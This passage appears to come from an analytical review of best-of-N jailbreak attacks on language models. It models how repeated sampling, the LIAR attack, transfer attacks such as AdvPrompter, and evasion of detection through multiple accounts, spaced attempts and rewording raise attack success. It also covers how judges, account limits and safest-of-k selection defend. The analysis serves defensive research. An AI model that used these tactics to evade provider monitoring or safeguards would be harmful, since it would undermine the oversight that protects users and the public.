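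An attacker may also need more than one success. If a project needs answers to ten separate questions and each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, 100 attempts per question give only a 1% chance of getting all ten answers, while 500 give a 94% chance. Needing several answers increases the number of attempts required, but an attacker who can retry freely can make those attempts.

### Limits on the number of attempts

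The argument that an attacker needs only one success holds only if failed attempts carry no risk. If each failure can expose the attacker, more attempts also give the provider more chances to catch them.

Let d be the chance that the provider closes the attacker's account after a failed attempt. The attacker keeps trying until either a success or a closed account ends the run, so the chance of success per account is

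p / [p + (1 - p)d]

With p = 0.01 and d = 0.05, the chance of success is about 17% per account, so the attacker would need about six accounts on average. Without the risk of losing the account, success would eventually be certain. If a second defense reduced p to 0.0001, the chance would fall to 0.2% per account, and the attacker would need about 500 accounts. Limits on N and defenses that lower p therefore strengthen each other.

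A provider can't close an account after a single flag, because harmless users get flagged too, but it can count each account's flags and close the account when there are too many. In the example with a p of 0.9, a judge that checks one response per prompt flags 86% of the attacker's responses and 5% of an ordinary user's. The attacker would reach 20 flags after about 23 attempts, while an ordinary user would almost never get that many in 50 requests.

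Counting flagged responses hardly works at a p of 0.01, since the judge flags 5.9% of the attacker's responses. But the model refuses nearly all of the attacker's requests, and few ordinary users receive dozens of refusals in a row, so the account's history provides much more evidence of a weak attack than any one set of responses.

The prompts may also make the attack easier to detect. Perplexity measures how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model. Beetham and colleagues found that Best-of-N's scrambled prompts have high perplexity, so a simple filter can catch them. Their attack, LIAR, uses natural-sounding text to avoid this, but it leaves the original request unchanged at the start of every prompt, so a provider could link the attempts by comparing their openings.

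The attacker can respond by using several accounts, spreading attempts over time or changing the wording more. Even a simple rate limit slows repeated sampling. At 100 prompts a day, 10,000 attempts from one account take 100 days. The size of d depends on the whole service, so a test of the model alone can't measure it.

An attacker can also search for prompts on a different model, where the target's provider can't see the failures. *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on other models using AdvPrompter, a model trained to write adversarial text against Vicuna 7B. With 100 attempts per request, it succeeded on 61.5% of requests to GPT-4.1 and 94.2% of requests to Llama 3.3 70B. The training needed no access to either target, although the final attempts did.

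If a developer releases a model's weights, none of these limits apply. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can leave out the selection step, the judge and the account limits, set the temperature freely and make as many attempts as they can afford. Only the refusals trained into the model remain, and further training can weaken those. Only a provider that controls access has the logarithmic advantage shown in the first table.

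### The same selection with the opposite goal

Beetham and colleagues treat jailbreaking as the reverse of selecting for safety. Their attack, LIAR, also draws several candidates and keeps the one with the highest reward, but it rewards harm. A small language model without safety training writes N different continuations of the harmful request, the attacker sends each version to the target, and a judge picks the most successful.

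In their framework, the ideal attacker chooses continuations that score well but still read like natural text. The chance of choosing a continuation is proportional to

(the small model's chance of writing it) × e^(R/λ)

where R is the harm reward and λ controls how strongly the attacker favors natural text over success. A defender who wants safe, natural responses could use the same formula with a safety reward in place of R. Sampling from this ideal distribution directly is impractical, so both sides can use best-of-N as an approximation.

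A method can serve both attackers and defenders for the same reason. *InfAlign* (2024) presents a way to train models with such selection in mind and tests it as a jailbreak defense, but warns that attackers could use it to train models toward harmful goals.

Beetham and colleagues give a theorem saying that the gap between LIAR and the ideal attacker is at most

KL / (N - 1)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the ideal attacker's choices differ from the small model's ordinary output. If KL is 10, the limit is 0.1 at N = 101 and 0.01 at N = 1,001.

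This limit can't apply to the success rate. Suppose that only one continuation in a million works. An ideal attacker who always chose it would have a KL of 13.8, so the limit on the gap at N = 101 would be 0.14. But 101 random continuations would include a working one only 0.01% of the time, so the actual gap would be almost 1. The theorem probably applies to a transformed reward. It supports the idea that more samples bring the attacker closer to the ideal, but it doesn't show that a few hundred are enough.

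LIAR's success varied greatly between models. Across six small open models, it averaged 33% with one attempt and 79% with 100, but on Llama 2 7B it rose only from 0.65% to 3.85%. If every request had been equally hard for Llama 2 7B, 100 attempts would have succeeded on about 48% of them. On GPT-4.1, LIAR reached 36.5% with 100 attempts. These rates may be too high because the test counted successes by matching keywords in the first 30 or so tokens.

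In the 2024 experiments on Vicuna 7B, making the attacker's small model less random raised single-attempt success from 12% to 19%, because its most likely continuations tended to work best. But success over 100 attempts fell from 95% to 85%, because the continuations became too similar.

#### Why the order of selection matters

The attacker and defender use the same procedure, but the defender selects first, so the attacker can only choose among the responses that remain.

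Suppose that both sides can rank responses perfectly by harmfulness and that all draws come from the same distribution. If the attacker makes 100 attempts and the defender returns the safest of 100 draws each time, the most harmful response the attacker receives will typically be more harmful than only about 5% of unfiltered responses. If the defender makes only five draws per attempt, that figure rises to about 63%. The defender therefore has a large advantage when it makes as many draws per attempt as the attacker makes attempts, but it has to generate 10,000 responses to answer 100 attempts.

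### Whether a defense lowers the curve or changes its slope

A defense can lower an attack's success rate at every number of attempts N, or it can make the success rate grow more slowly as N increases. Only the second effect provides more protection, relative to an undefended model, as the attacker makes more attempts.

If a defense divides every request's per-attempt success probability p by 20, the attacker needs about 20 times as many attempts to reach the same success rate. The slope of the curve at large N stays the same. A judge that independently misses 5% of harmful responses has this effect on hard requests, where p is small.

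Perfect safest-of-k selection changes the slope, at least if q doesn't vary between versions. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a power law with exponent b appears when the share of requests with a p below x shrinks in proportion to x^b. Selection replaces each p with p^k. Since p^k is below x only when p is below x^(1/k), the share becomes proportional to x^(b/k), and the exponent falls from b to b/k. With b = 0.4, making ten times as many attempts removes 60% of the remaining failures. With five draws per attempt, the exponent is 0.08, and the same increase removes only 17%.

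When q does vary, the result depends on what makes a request hard. Biroli's model has two barriers, one set by the request alone and one that also depends on the version. If the first barrier is high, every version has a low q, and selection multiplies that protection. If the second is usually high but occasionally very low, the attacker mainly needs to find one of the rare versions where it is low, and selection does little against those. His fits suggest that differences between requests come mostly from the first barrier on Gemma 2 9B and from the second on Llama 3.1 8B. Selection should therefore flatten the curve more on Gemma, but nobody appears to have tested this.

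A third kind of defense blocks some requests completely, whatever the wording, so the attack success rate levels off below 100% as attempts increase. The classifiers that Zhang and colleagues tested blocked some requests completely when the prompt was repeated unchanged, but not when it was varied.

Measurements of real defenses mostly show a lower curve. Hughes and colleagues found similar slopes on many models, but the level of the curve varied widely. When Zhang and colleagues tested SemanticSmooth on Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker needed roughly three to five times as many prompts to reach the same success rate. That factor rose slightly between one attempt and 100, but the test used only 100 requests, so the rise could be due to chance.

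Circuit breaking, the training method that disrupts harmful processing inside a model, may change which requests are hard for the attacker instead of making all of them harder by the same factor. Hughes and colleagues found that the order in which requests succeeded against a circuit-broken model had correlations of only 0.3 to 0.5 with the order on other models, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 between most ordinary models.

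The attacker can also change how steeply the success rate rises with the number of samples. Hughes and colleagues found that it rose more steeply when they randomly augmented the request than when they repeated it unchanged. A defense that slows this rise for one attack may only lower the success rate for another, without slowing its rise.

Biroli draws an unexpected conclusion for developers. If two models have the same typical barrier, the one with more variation between requests is weaker against a few attempts but stronger against many. The table compares two log-normal distributions of p, both with a median of 1%. The spread is the standard deviation of the logarithm of p:

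| Requests still without a success | Spread of 0.5 | Spread of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 attempts | 89% | 77% |
| After 1,000 attempts | 0.2% | 11% |
| After 10,000 attempts | under 0.001% | 1.1% |

The model whose requests vary more in difficulty is jailbroken on more of them at first, because some are easy, but its hardest requests take many more attempts. This makes it much safer against a persistent attacker if the hardest requests are the ones that could help someone build a weapon, but its better result at 10,000 attempts matters little if they are mild requests that the model happens to refuse firmly.
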